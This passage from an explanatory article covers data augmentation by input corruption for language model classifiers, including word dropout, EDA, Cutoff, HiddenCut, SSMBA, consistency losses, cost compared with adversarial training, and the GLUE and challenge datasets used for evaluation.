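# Data augmentation by input corruption in language models: generalisation and label preservation

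## Background: fine-tuning, distribution shift and data augmentation

Data augmentation by input corruption means training a language model on damaged copies of its training examples as well as the originals. A program removes part of a text at random but keeps the original label. This is meant to make the model draw on many cues in a text instead of a few, so that it does better on text unlike its training data. Researchers developed the technique mainly for text classifiers, and in 2025 and 2026 some applied it to pretraining generative models.

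Data augmentation by input corruption relies on the original label still being correct after the input is changed. The review "The plot is thin but I loved it" is positive. It stays positive if "thin" is deleted, but deleting "loved" leaves only the criticism of the plot, so the text no longer supports the label.

### From text to a trained classifier

Before a language model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". The model stores a learned vector of d numbers for every entry in the vocabulary and looks up one vector per token. A text of L tokens becomes a table with L rows and d columns, called the embedding matrix. Each row is one token's vector, and each column holds one feature across all the tokens, though seldom a feature that a person could name. In the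 base version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, d is 768, so a sentence of 20 tokens becomes 15,360 numbers.

BERT is a transformer, a neural network that passes this matrix through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every row with a weighted mix of information from the other rows, so the vector for "bank" ends up different in "river bank" and "bank loan". Developers first pretrain such a network on large amounts of unlabelled text. During pretraining, BERT learns to fill in hidden words, while a generative model learns to predict the next token.

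Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, labelled dataset. The developer adds an output layer that turns the network's final vectors into a probability for each label, then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For an example x with correct label y, it equals −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y. The loss is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. It depends only on this probability, not on what in the text led to it. As McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, if a shallow rule of thumb gives correct outputs often enough, learning anything better reduces the loss very little.

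Most fine-tuning also uses dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, in which a model performs well on its training examples at the expense of new ones. At each training step, dropout sets a random share p of the network's internal values to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps their expected size unchanged. It is turned off at test time. Ordinary dropout zeroes individual values, so some information about every token normally remains, whereas input corruption can remove a word entirely.

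### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

Researchers commonly collect one body of labelled text and split it at random into a training set and a test set. The share of test examples that the model labels correctly is its in-distribution accuracy. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, write P_train and P_test for the distributions of the training and test data, and call the setting out-of-distribution (OOD) when P_train ≠ P_test. OOD accuracy is the model's accuracy on the test data in that setting. They add that the field has no standard definition of an OOD example, and in practice the term covers anything from a new genre to sentences written to make a model fail.

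A model can do well on held-out data from its training distribution and badly on data from a different one. Suppose a classifier is trained on reviews of horror films and romances, where 80% of the horror reviews are negative and 80% of the romance reviews are positive. If it uses only genre, it scores 80% on held-out reviews from the same collection. On a site with only horror reviews, 80% of them positive, it scores 20%. It would label "the best horror film in years" negative in both places, but positive horror reviews are much more common on the second site. Genre is a spurious cue here because it correlates with the label in the training data, but changing a film's genre would not by itself change whether the reviewer liked it.

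Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained classifiers on about 1,700 film reviews from IMDB. Simple linear models gave "horror" a high weight as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. They then had people rewrite reviews to reverse the sentiment and leave everything else unchanged. The accuracy of a support vector machine, a linear classifier using weighted word counts, fell from 80.0% on the original reviews to 51.0% on the rewritten ones, which is about chance. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%, perhaps because its pretraining had included much text in which the spurious patterns did not hold.

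In another experiment relevant to corruption, they deleted the spans that the editors had changed from the training reviews, which left text compatible with either label, and trained on the remainder. On intact test reviews, the support vector machine reached 57.8% accuracy and BERT 49.2%. The remaining text therefore carried enough spurious signal for at least the simpler model to beat chance.

A random split into training and test sets leaves spurious cues undetected, because both sets contain them. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give an example from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does follow, in either the training set or the test set, so a model that treats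 "cat" as evidence against the inference gains accuracy on both.

### Data augmentation and label preservation

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of existing examples as well as on the originals. It increases the number and variety of examples (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2021, *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP*) without the need to label new text. For an example with input x and label y, applying an alteration T adds the pair (T(x), y) to the training set.

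That pair is correct only if the change is label-preserving. Let f(x) be the correct label of x. Then T preserves the label of x when

f(T(x)) = f(x).

The function f represents the judgement a competent reader would make under the rules of the task, not the model, and a program making copies has no access to it. For a random change, the equation may hold on some draws and fail on others, so what matters in practice is the probability that it holds. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) calls this probability "safety", a term taken from work on images. At 95% safety, making 100,000 copies adds about 5,000 false labels to the training data.

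Whether a change preserves the label depends on both the change and the task. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) observes that inserting random words usually leaves an article's topic unchanged but can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. Bayer and colleagues note that replacing one name with another seldom affects a sentence's sentiment, while adding a single "not" can invert it.

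High safety, meaning a high likelihood that the label is preserved, is easier to achieve with images than with text. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a mirror flip, a slight rotation or a shift in colour, and the developer can make each of these changes as small as the task requires. There are exceptions, such as a 6 that becomes a 9 when turned upside down. Text consists of discrete units, so it has no equivalent of a two-degree rotation. Pluščec and Šnajder (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, stress that changing one word can change the meaning of the whole sentence. The number of words changed is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the label.

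### Two demands on a useful copy

An augmented copy is useful if it keeps its label and differs enough from the original to add something to the training. The second condition matters more for large pretrained models. Bayer and colleagues report evidence that many augmentation methods don't improve such models, because pretraining has already made them insensitive to changes like synonym replacement. Pluščec and Šnajder point out that randomly deleting and swapping words, which may not preserve the label, has improved accuracy more than the safer methods of replacing words with synonyms and inserting synonyms. This advantage was not clear when Chen and colleagues classified news articles with few labelled examples. Accuracy was 78.8% without augmentation, 79.4% with synonym replacement and 79.6% with random deletion, with reported uncertainties of five points or more.

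The two demands conflict because both depend on how much the program changes the text. Removing more of the text makes the copy less like the original, but also raises the chance that the program has removed whatever determined the label.

*Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) measured a closely related tension on images. It defined the Affinity of an augmentation as A(m, D′) − A(m, D), where A is accuracy, m is a model trained on unaltered data, D is a validation set and D′ is the same set after the augmentation. A value near zero means that the model classifies the altered images about as accurately as the originals. Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation, because more varied data should be harder to fit. Across 204 augmentations of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 223 of the larger ImageNet, neither measure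 alone predicted test accuracy. Higher Affinity improved accuracy when Diversity was equal, and higher Diversity generally improved it when Affinity was equal. As the probability of rotating each image by 60 degrees rose from 10% to 90%, Affinity fell steadily, while test accuracy peaked at an intermediate probability. *DivAug* (2021) also found the two quantities partly opposed and suggested that a balance between them might work best.

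Affinity measures whether a model still recognises an altered input. It differs from safety, which concerns whether the label is still right, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) lists "correctness" and "faithfulness" among affinity's other names. Blanking out a 16-pixel square in CIFAR-10 photographs lowered the accuracy of a model trained without augmentation by more than 15 points, yet training with such images raised test accuracy by more than two points. A person can usually still tell what a photograph with a missing patch shows. The most valuable altered copies are like these, with labels that still hold and inputs that the model does not yet handle.

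Preserving the label limits how far a copy can depart from its original, and mild copies may add little once data are plentiful. In the experiments in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, the best set of label-preserving changes raised BERT's accuracy from 64.7% to 76.2% with ten labelled IMDB reviews per class. With 2,500 per class, accuracy fell slightly, from 90.0% to 89.7%.

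### The datasets

Research on corrupted copies uses a few public datasets. Five come from GLUE, a benchmark of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues gathered in *GLUE* (2018). The sizes below for these five come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). For the challenge sets, the second column names the data on which researchers usually train the model before testing it.

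| Dataset | Training data | Evaluation examples | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 sentences | 872 | accuracy |
| MNLI | 392,702 sentence pairs | 9,815 (matched) | accuracy |
| CoLA | 8,551 sentences | 1,043 | Matthews correlation |
| QQP | 363,846 question pairs | 40,430 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | 5,749 sentence pairs | 1,500 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| HANS | MNLI | 30,000 | accuracy |
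| PAWS-QQP | QQP | 677 | accuracy |
| Adversarial NLI | MNLI, often with SNLI | 3,200 | accuracy |
| IMDB, counterfactual set | IMDB reviews | 488 | accuracy |
| IMDB, contrast set | IMDB reviews | 488 | accuracy |

SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. MNLI tests natural language inference (NLI). Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Its evaluation data have a "matched" section from the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" section from other genres. In CoLA, the model must decide whether a sentence is grammatical. About 70% of the sentences are, so the score is the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for uninformed guessing. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the model must decide whether the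 two questions mean the same thing. In STS-B, the label rates how similar two sentences are in meaning from 1 to 5, and even a small change in meaning can make the original label wrong.

GLUE is an old benchmark, but researchers still use it to compare methods. *LiME* (2026), for example, uses six of its tasks. According to Yang and colleagues, more than 20 single models had beaten the human baseline on GLUE by 2023. On GLUE-X, a version with test data from other domains, the best model at the time averaged 74.6%, compared with 80.1% for people.

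The challenge sets are harder because they are designed to make models that rely on a known spurious cue fail. HANS targets word overlap in NLI. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MNLI's training data that support the rule that overlap implies entailment, and only 261 that contradict it. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which mostly scored below 10% on the HANS examples where the rule fails, compared with 50% for chance.

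PAWS-QQP is a similar test for paraphrase. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) swapped words within Quora questions to make pairs with the same vocabulary but often different meanings. They illustrate this with flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on these pairs. About 31% of the pairs are true paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score nearly as well.

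To build Adversarial NLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write hypotheses that a trained model would misjudge, and had others check the labels. They repeated this over three rounds against stronger models. After training on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 90.8% on matched MNLI and 90.6% on mismatched MNLI, so the change of genre barely affected its accuracy. It scored 31.1% on Adversarial NLI, where chance is 33%. This score is low partly because the test contains only examples that fooled BERT or RoBERTa models.

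The two edited IMDB sets contain reviews that people changed just enough to reverse the sentiment. Crowd workers wrote the counterfactual set for Kaushik and colleagues, and researchers familiar with the task wrote the contrast set for Gardner and colleagues. One contrast-set edit made a negative review positive partly by changing "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious". BERT's accuracy dropped from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the contrast set, while human accuracy barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%, so the edited reviews are not simply harder to read. Gardner and colleagues caution that such a test has only negative predictive power, meaning that it can show that a model relies on the wrong cues but cannot rule this out, because no set of edits covers every way a text might vary.

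## How tokens, features and spans are removed

A program can remove information from the text, from the matrix of token embeddings for that text, or from the vectors the model's layers compute. The choice affects how much of a removed word the model can still recover and whether it can detect that anything is missing.

### Word dropout and random edits

Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, proposed word dropout for a very simple classifier. Their network averages the embeddings of all the words in a text, passes the average through a few layers and outputs a label. During training, a random draw for each word decides whether to keep it, and the network averages only the words that remain:

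z = (1/|X̂|) Σ v_w, summed over the words w in X̂.

Here X̂ is the set of words kept, |X̂| is the number of words in that set, and v_w is the embedding of word w. A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible subsets, so a 20-word sentence has 1,048,576. Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge that randomly dropping words might remove "horrible" from "the crab rangoon was especially horrible". They used the method anyway because far fewer words predict the label than do not, and it consistently improved this network.

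Other versions of word dropout put something in the word's place. Zhang and Yang (2018), in *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification*, replaced each dropped word with UNK, a token that normally stands for any word outside the vocabulary. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) zeroed the embeddings of word types, meaning every occurrence of a chosen word. If a review calls a film "dull" twice, this method removes both instances or neither, whereas dropping tokens individually can leave one for the model to use.

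Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), from 2019, edits the text before the model receives it. Its four operations replace words with synonyms, insert synonyms at random positions, swap pairs of words and delete words at random. *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always* (Wang, 2022) shows their effects on a line from a film review, "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life". Synonym replacement changed "human comedy" to "homo funniness". Insertion added "man" and "stunned" in the middle of phrases, and swapping produced "roads back A of life". Deletion removed "sad", "the" and "of", so the line ended "on back roads life".

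All four results are bad English, but only deletion and synonym replacement removed any of the original words. Wang argues that swapping and insertion are therefore safer for sentiment, which often depends on a few keywords. Even a clumsy copy can keep its label if those keywords remain. EDA sometimes returns an exact copy of the original, for instance when it finds no synonym to insert or when a second swap undoes the first.

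Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) avoided deletion in *AEDA* because they thought losing information could mislead the network. Their method only inserts punctuation marks at random places, so it keeps every word in its original order, though a word's position in the sequence may change.

### Cutoff

*A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach for Natural Language Understanding* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced Cutoff, which removes parts of the embedding matrix instead of parts of the text. It sets entries of the L × d matrix to zero in one of three ways. Token cutoff zeroes whole rows, feature cutoff zeroes whole columns, and span cutoff zeroes a block of consecutive rows.

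Token cutoff sets the rows of a randomly chosen share r of the tokens to zero. In BERT, each row is the sum of three embeddings, which represent the token, its position in the sequence, and its segment. The segment distinguishes the first text from the second in a pair such as a premise and a hypothesis. Token cutoff zeroes all three embeddings. If it zeroed only the token's own embedding, the row would still contain information about the missing token's position and segment.

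Feature cutoff picks a share r of the d features and sets them to zero for every token in the sequence, so every word remains but loses part of its representation. Zhang and Yang had already tried this under the name "semantic dropout". They reasoned, as do Shen and colleagues, that different features may carry different parts of a word's meaning, so a model that loses some of them has to learn to use the rest.

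Span cutoff removes neighbouring tokens together. The length of the span is

l = ⌊rL⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The program draws a start s at random from {0, 1, …, L − l}, counting the first token as 0, and zeroes the rows from s to s + l − 1. Shen and colleagues expected spans to make harder copies than scattered tokens. They took the idea from SpanBERT, a variant of BERT whose developers had found that predicting missing spans was a more demanding pretraining task than predicting single tokens. A reader can often guess one missing word from the words beside it, but a span takes some of those neighbours away too.

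A favourable SST-2 sentence illustrates the method. It describes actors so charismatic that one would gladly hear them read out a phone book. One copy omits "so much charisma", another omits "happy to listen" and a third omits "reading the phone book", but all three keep the positive label. A model that has learned to rely on "charisma" must use other evidence to classify the first copy.

Because the span length l is rounded down, span cutoff at r = 0.1 removes nothing from inputs of fewer than 10 tokens and only one token from inputs of 10 to 19 tokens. The average SST-2 example is 11 tokens long (Ng, Cho and Ghassemi, 2020, *SSMBA*), so at this ratio span cutoff and token cutoff are nearly the same method on much of that dataset.

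Shen and colleagues also applied Cutoff to machine translation, where they removed parts of both the source sentence and its translation. Token cutoff worked best. They suggest that cutting a span from each side leaves two texts that no longer correspond, which may make the pair too difficult to learn from.

### How Cutoff differs from dropout

Ordinary dropout also sets entries of the embedding matrix to zero, but it draws each entry separately. Consider this sentence:

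"The plot is thin and the ending drags but I loved the cast and laughed from start to finish."

It has 20 tokens, counting each word and the full stop as one token and excluding the special markers BERT adds at the beginning and end. The table compares the methods for BERT's 768 features at r = 0.15, with dropout at the same rate.

| Method | What becomes zero | Entries zeroed | Non-zero entries left for "loved" | Possible copies |
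|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | separate entries | about 2,304 | about 653 of 768 | practically unlimited |
| Token cutoff | any 3 rows | 2,304 | 0 or 768 | 1,140 |
| Feature cutoff | any 115 columns | 2,300 | 653 of 768 | practically unlimited |
| Span cutoff | 3 consecutive rows | 2,304 | 0 or 768 | 18 |

All four zero about 15% of the matrix, but they distribute the zeros differently. With dropout, "loved" loses about 115 of its values and keeps the other 653, which is usually plenty to identify the word. The chance that dropout removes all 768 values of a given token is 0.15⁷⁶⁸, or about 1 in 10⁶³³. Token cutoff removes "loved" completely in 15% of copies and leaves it intact in the rest. One draw might take "thin", "the" and "start":

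"The plot is ▢ and the ending drags but I loved ▢ cast and laughed from ▢ to finish."

Span cutoff with s = 9 removes "I loved the":

"The plot is thin and the ending drags but ▢ ▢ ▢ cast and laughed from start to finish."

The review is still positive because "laughed from start to finish" remains. Of the 18 possible spans, three include "loved", but only one includes the first token and only one includes the last, so span cutoff removes words at the edges of a text less often than words in the middle. Token cutoff is equally likely to remove any word.

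Feature cutoff and dropout leave "loved" with about the same number of values, but when feature cutoff removes the 40th feature from "loved", it also removes it from "laughed". Dropout might zero that feature in "loved" and leave it intact in "laughed", so the model could still get similar information from the second word.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, found that removing whole words helped their model in a way that removing separate values from word embeddings did not. They trained the model to compress a sentence into a single vector and then reproduce the sentence from it, one word at a time. At each step of writing the sentence, the model also received the correct previous word, which helped so much that it tended to ignore the vector. Replacing a share of those previous words with UNK made the model use the vector more, but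 applying ordinary dropout to their embeddings did not help. The task was not classification, but the result fits the idea that a model must lose whole words before it uses other information.

When Zhang and Yang removed features, they scaled up the remaining values, as dropout does. They saw no need for this when they replaced words with UNK, because the sequence kept its length and every position still held an ordinary embedding.

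Cutoff randomly chooses what to remove, which adds little computation. Shen and colleagues contrast this with adversarial training, which changes the embeddings in the direction that most increases the model's loss. Finding that direction requires at least one additional backward pass through the network, a computationally intensive step that calculates how the loss depends on each value.

### Visible gaps and closed-up text

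Cutoff sets each removed token's row to zero, which also erases its position. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so removing "I loved the" makes the numbering skip from 8 to 12. EDA deletes words before the model numbers the tokens, so deleting the same words moves "cast" from position 12 to position 9.

*BART* (2019), a model pretrained to restore corrupted documents, used several kinds of corruption that differ in how much they reveal about the missing text. Masking replaces each chosen token with a special mask token. Deletion removes the token, so the model also has to infer which positions are missing. Text infilling replaces a whole span with one mask token, whatever the span's length, so the input shows where the gap is but the model has to infer how many tokens are missing. The table shows each kind of corruption applied to the same three words.

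| Treatment of "I loved the" | Result | Is the place visible? | Is the length visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mask or zeroed row per token | "drags but ▢ ▢ ▢ cast and laughed" | yes | yes |
| One mask for the span | "drags but ▢ cast and laughed" | yes | no |
| Deletion | "drags but cast and laughed" | no | no |

BART was trained to recover the original text, so gaps that were harder to fill made the task harder. In data augmentation the model has to predict the label, and the main risk of deleting words without leaving a gap is that the text can look complete but mean something else. Deleting "not" from "The film is not good" gives "The film is good", a normal positive sentence with a negative label. Leaving a gap gives "The film is ▢ good". That text does not support the negative label either, but the gap gives the model some sign that the evidence is incomplete, since the missing word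 might have been "not", "very" or "quite".

Real texts do not contain mask tokens or zeroed rows, so a model trained with these visible gaps is partly trained on inputs it will never receive in use. Deletion adds no artificial symbol, and some of the resulting texts read like headlines or hurried messages.

Experiments by Iyyer and colleagues offer a little evidence on whether to leave dropped words out or replace them with zeros. Word dropout improved their averaging network, which left the dropped words out. In their recursive networks, which combine words step by step along a sentence's grammatical structure, they replaced each dropped word with a vector of zeros. Accuracy on sentiment did not change significantly, and accuracy on question answering fell slightly. However, the networks differed in much more than how they handled dropped words, so the comparison does not show which method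 is better.

A token may be only part of a word, so token cutoff can remove "watch" from "unwatchable" (split into "un", "watch" and "able") and leave pieces from which the model can probably guess the missing one. EDA works on whole words, so it cannot leave such fragments.

### HiddenCut

HiddenCut, a method from 2021, cuts spans from the hidden states, the vectors that each transformer layer passes to the next, and leaves the embedding matrix intact. After every layer, it zeroes the vectors at a run of consecutive positions. The method was motivated by evidence that much of the information in these networks is redundant and that fine-tuning does not use it effectively, which hurts accuracy on text from other domains. Removing part of the hidden states should push the model to use more of what remains.

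Unlike span cutoff, HiddenCut does not draw the start of the span evenly from the whole text. It draws from the tokens that receive the most attention. To calculate attention, a layer turns each token's vector into three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V, the calculation is

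A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k), output = AV,

where d_k is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d_k stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The entry A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, and the layer's output for token i is the average of all the values under these weights.

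The sum of column j therefore measures how much attention token j receives from the whole text. A layer performs several of these calculations in parallel, in units called heads, so the score for a token is an average over the heads:

a_j = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_i A_ij⁽ʰ⁾,

where H is the number of heads. In the 20-token review, the scores add up to 20 and average 1. Suppose that "loved" scores 2.6 and "laughed" 2.1, which puts both among the highest. The program picks one of the top-scoring tokens at random as the start of the span. If it picks "loved" and the span is three tokens long, it zeroes the vectors for "loved", "the" and "cast". This aims the removal at words that the model already relies on, although those may also be the words that determine the label. A later section compares this rule with other ways of choosing spans.

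Cutting hidden states is meant to reduce the information about the affected words without erasing it. By the end of the first layer, attention has mixed some of the vector for "loved" into the vectors for "I", "but" and "laughed". Zeroing the vector for "loved" at that point leaves this information in the other vectors, where later layers can use it.

Shen and colleagues had chosen the input layer for the opposite reason. In a transformer, every hidden vector can contain information from every token, so they removed tokens before the first layer to make sure the model could not use them at all. Compared with removal at the input, the traces that HiddenCut leaves make it more likely that the original label still has some support when the span covers an important word, but they also let the model keep using the cue that the cut was meant to remove.

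HiddenCut also makes label preservation harder to check, because a competent reader can't judge from hidden vectors whether a review is still positive, as they could from the text with three words missing. Feature cutoff has the same problem, so with both methods developers have to judge the damage indirectly, from how the trained model performs.

### SSMBA

Ng and colleagues designed SSMBA to produce copies that read as natural text. It corrupts a sentence, then uses a masked language model such as BERT to repair it by filling in words. They describe natural text as lying on a "manifold", a small region within the space of all possible token sequences. Random corruption moves a sentence off the manifold, and the repair moves it back to a nearby point, usually a different sentence.

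The program first chooses a share r of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of them with a mask and 10% with random tokens from the vocabulary, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. BERT's developers used the same mixture in pretraining, so the language model receives the kind of corrupted text it was trained to reconstruct. The language model then assigns a probability to each word that might fill a position, and the program samples a word from that distribution. For classification, Ng and colleagues used RoBERTa as the language model and made five copies of every training example.

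At r = 0.2, the program would choose four tokens of the film review. If it masked "plot", "thin", "cast" and "start", the language model might produce:

"The story is slow and the ending drags but I loved the music and laughed from beginning to finish."

The classifier receives a copy with no gaps or masks. The copy may differ from the original by fewer than four words, because the language model can restore an original word. The share of tokens that change is therefore usually below r, and the same r corrupts the input less here than in token cutoff.

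Fluency doesn't guarantee a correct label. The language model chooses words that suit the context, without using the review's label. If the program masks "loved" in "I loved the cast", the model could fill the gap with "hated", and the review may no longer be positive. The sentence would still be fluent, so a person or program looking for damaged examples would find nothing odd about it. Ng and colleagues allow for this by either keeping the original label or assigning a new one with a classifier trained on the unaltered data. CBERT, another method they tested, fine-tunes the language model to use the label when filling gaps. This requires additional training for each dataset, which SSMBA avoids.

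The program can draw the new words from the language model's whole vocabulary or only from the k most probable candidates. A small k gives safer and more predictable sentences. Ng and colleagues compared these options using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews in the baby category and tested on reviews of other kinds of clothing. Drawing from the whole vocabulary improved OOD accuracy the most, and limits between 1 and 50 words all did about equally well. The quality of the language model mattered little. A RoBERTa model with 82 million parameters gave a gain of 0.73 percentage points, and one with 355 million gave 0.78.

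SSMBA makes all its copies before the classifier's training begins, so the classifier trains on the same five copies of each example, whereas Cutoff makes its copies during fine-tuning and can create a new one each time an example is used. SSMBA also takes more computation, since a language model has to process every copy and the training set becomes six times as large. In Ng and colleagues' experiments, training on the enlarged data took about five times as long as training on the originals alone.

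## How corrupted copies are used in training

Cutoff processes a text and its corrupted copies in the same training step, so it can penalise any differences between the model's predictions for them.

### The training objective

Suppose a program makes N corrupted copies x₁, …, x_N of an input x with label y. Shen and colleagues train the model to minimise

L = CE(x, y) + α Σ CE(xᵢ, y) + β JS(x, x₁, …, x_N),

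where the sum runs over the N copies. CE(x, y) is the cross-entropy loss on the original. The second term applies the same loss to each copy and uses the original's label, so it teaches the model something false whenever the corruption has changed the correct answer. The weight α determines how much the copies count relative to the original.

The last term, weighted by β, is a consistency loss, which penalises the model for giving different predictions on different copies of one example. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predictions lie from their average. Shen and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 for both weights and chose between them using validation data.

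To calculate the consistency loss, let p₀ be the model's prediction for the original and p₁, …, p_N its predictions for the copies. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one per label. The program first averages them:

p̄ = (1/(N+1)) Σ pᵢ.

It then measures how far each prediction is from this average and takes the mean:

JS = (1/(N+1)) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, defined as KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)), summed over the labels k. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

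Take a favourable review with one copy. The model gives the labels positive and negative probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.6, 0.4) for the copy, which has lost a useful word. The average is (0.75, 0.25), and the two divergences are

KL(p₀ ‖ p̄) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.164 − 0.092 = 0.072

KL(p₁ ‖ p̄) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) ≈ −0.134 + 0.188 = 0.054.

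The consistency loss is about 0.063. The cross-entropy is 0.105 for the original and 0.511 for the copy, so with both weights at 1, the total loss is about 0.679. The consistency loss makes up 9% of that total.

The consistency loss does not use the label y, so it would be zero if the model predicted (0.1, 0.9) for both texts, even though both predictions would be confidently wrong. Only the cross-entropy terms would penalise these errors.

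The Jensen-Shannon loss also has an upper limit, which is ln 2 (about 0.69) for two predictions. Shen and colleagues preferred it to comparing the predictions in pairs, partly to save computation. They counted 2^(N+1) pairwise terms, but N + 1 predictions form only N(N + 1) ordered pairs. With three copies (N = 3), the pairwise loss has 12 terms and the Jensen-Shannon loss has 4, and either takes almost no time to calculate compared with running the network.

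*HiddenCut* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same three-part objective. Its consistency loss sums the divergences of the copies' predictions from the average prediction instead of taking their mean, so it tends to grow with the number of copies unless the developer lowers its weight.

### How much the consistency loss adds

Shen and colleagues varied β on MNLI while using span cutoff and keeping α at 1.

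| Weight of the consistency loss (β) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy (%) | 88.21 | 88.27 | 88.32 | 88.36 | 88.12 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the consistency loss consistently improves accuracy, although at a weight of 3 accuracy was lower than without the loss. The best setting gained 0.15 percentage points, which would be about 15 more correct answers on the 9,815 sentence pairs in MNLI's matched evaluation set. The standard error of a single accuracy near 88% on a set of this size is about 0.33 points. The error of a difference is smaller when both models answer the same questions, but Shen and colleagues give one figure per weight and don't report how much results vary between training runs. They also picked the best weight on the same data they used to measure the gain. Accuracy rose steadily as the weight increased from 0 to 1, which is some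 evidence of a real but very small effect.

Most of the improvement on MNLI came from training on the copies with ordinary cross-entropy. This alone added about 0.6 points to the 87.6% that RoBERTa-base scored without Cutoff.

The consistency loss made more difference in translation. Shen and colleagues measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation. On one German-to-English dataset, the standard model scored 34.4. Cutoff raised this to 36.7 without the consistency loss and to 37.6 with it. On an English-to-German dataset, the loss added only 0.2, from 28.9 to 29.1. One possible reason the loss helps more in translation than in classification is that a translation model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Training the model to match two of these predictions gives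 it information about which alternatives are plausible, whereas cross-entropy rewards only the token in the reference translation. A sentiment classifier has only two labels, so matching its predictions would add little to the information in the correct label.

### Cost compared with adversarial training

FreeLB and SMART, two adversarial training methods for language models, adjust the embeddings in T steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, and a final pair of passes then updates the model.

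| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes, as Shen and colleagues count them | Backward passes per original example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cutoff with one copy | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| FreeLB or SMART | 1 + T | 1 + T | 1 + T |

Shen and colleagues count two forward passes for Cutoff, because it processes twice as many inputs, but only one backward pass. A single backward pass can cover both the original and the copy, but it takes about twice the work of an ordinary one because the loss depends on the predictions for both. If that pass is counted as two, Cutoff with one copy takes about as much computation as adversarial training with T = 1, and about half as much as adversarial training with T = 3. Even compared with T = 1, Cutoff can be faster, because a computer can process the original and the copy in parallel, whereas adversarial training must finish one pass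 to compute the input for the next.

Span cutoff took less compute and did not lose accuracy in the tests. With the large version of RoBERTa, it averaged 90.3 over eight GLUE tasks, compared with 90.0 for SMART and 89.8 for FreeLB. Back-translation, which makes a copy by translating a text into another language and back, averaged 90.1 when combined with consistency training. These averages are too close to show much about which kind of copy is best.

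### Does agreement imply accuracy?

The theoretical argument for rewarding agreement comes from multi-view learning, in which a model makes predictions from different parts of the same example, called views. A web page, for instance, has its own text and the text of the links that point to it. Shen and colleagues cite the following bound, where p₁ and p₂ are the labels predicted from two views:

P(p₁ ≠ p₂) ≥ max{P_err(p₁), P_err(p₂)}.

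According to this bound, if the two sets of predictions differ on 5% of examples, neither set can be wrong on more than 5%. Training the model to make the two sets match would therefore force its error rate down.

The bound is false without further conditions. A classifier that labels every review positive never disagrees with itself, but is wrong on half of a balanced test set. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) proves more generally that for any two error rates a and b below one half, there are two classifiers with those error rates that disagree on only a fraction |a − b| of the examples. Two classifiers that are each wrong 20% of the time may never disagree, because they may be wrong about the same texts. Low disagreement shows that two error rates are similar, but both can still be high.

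With two labels, the predictions differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates, then

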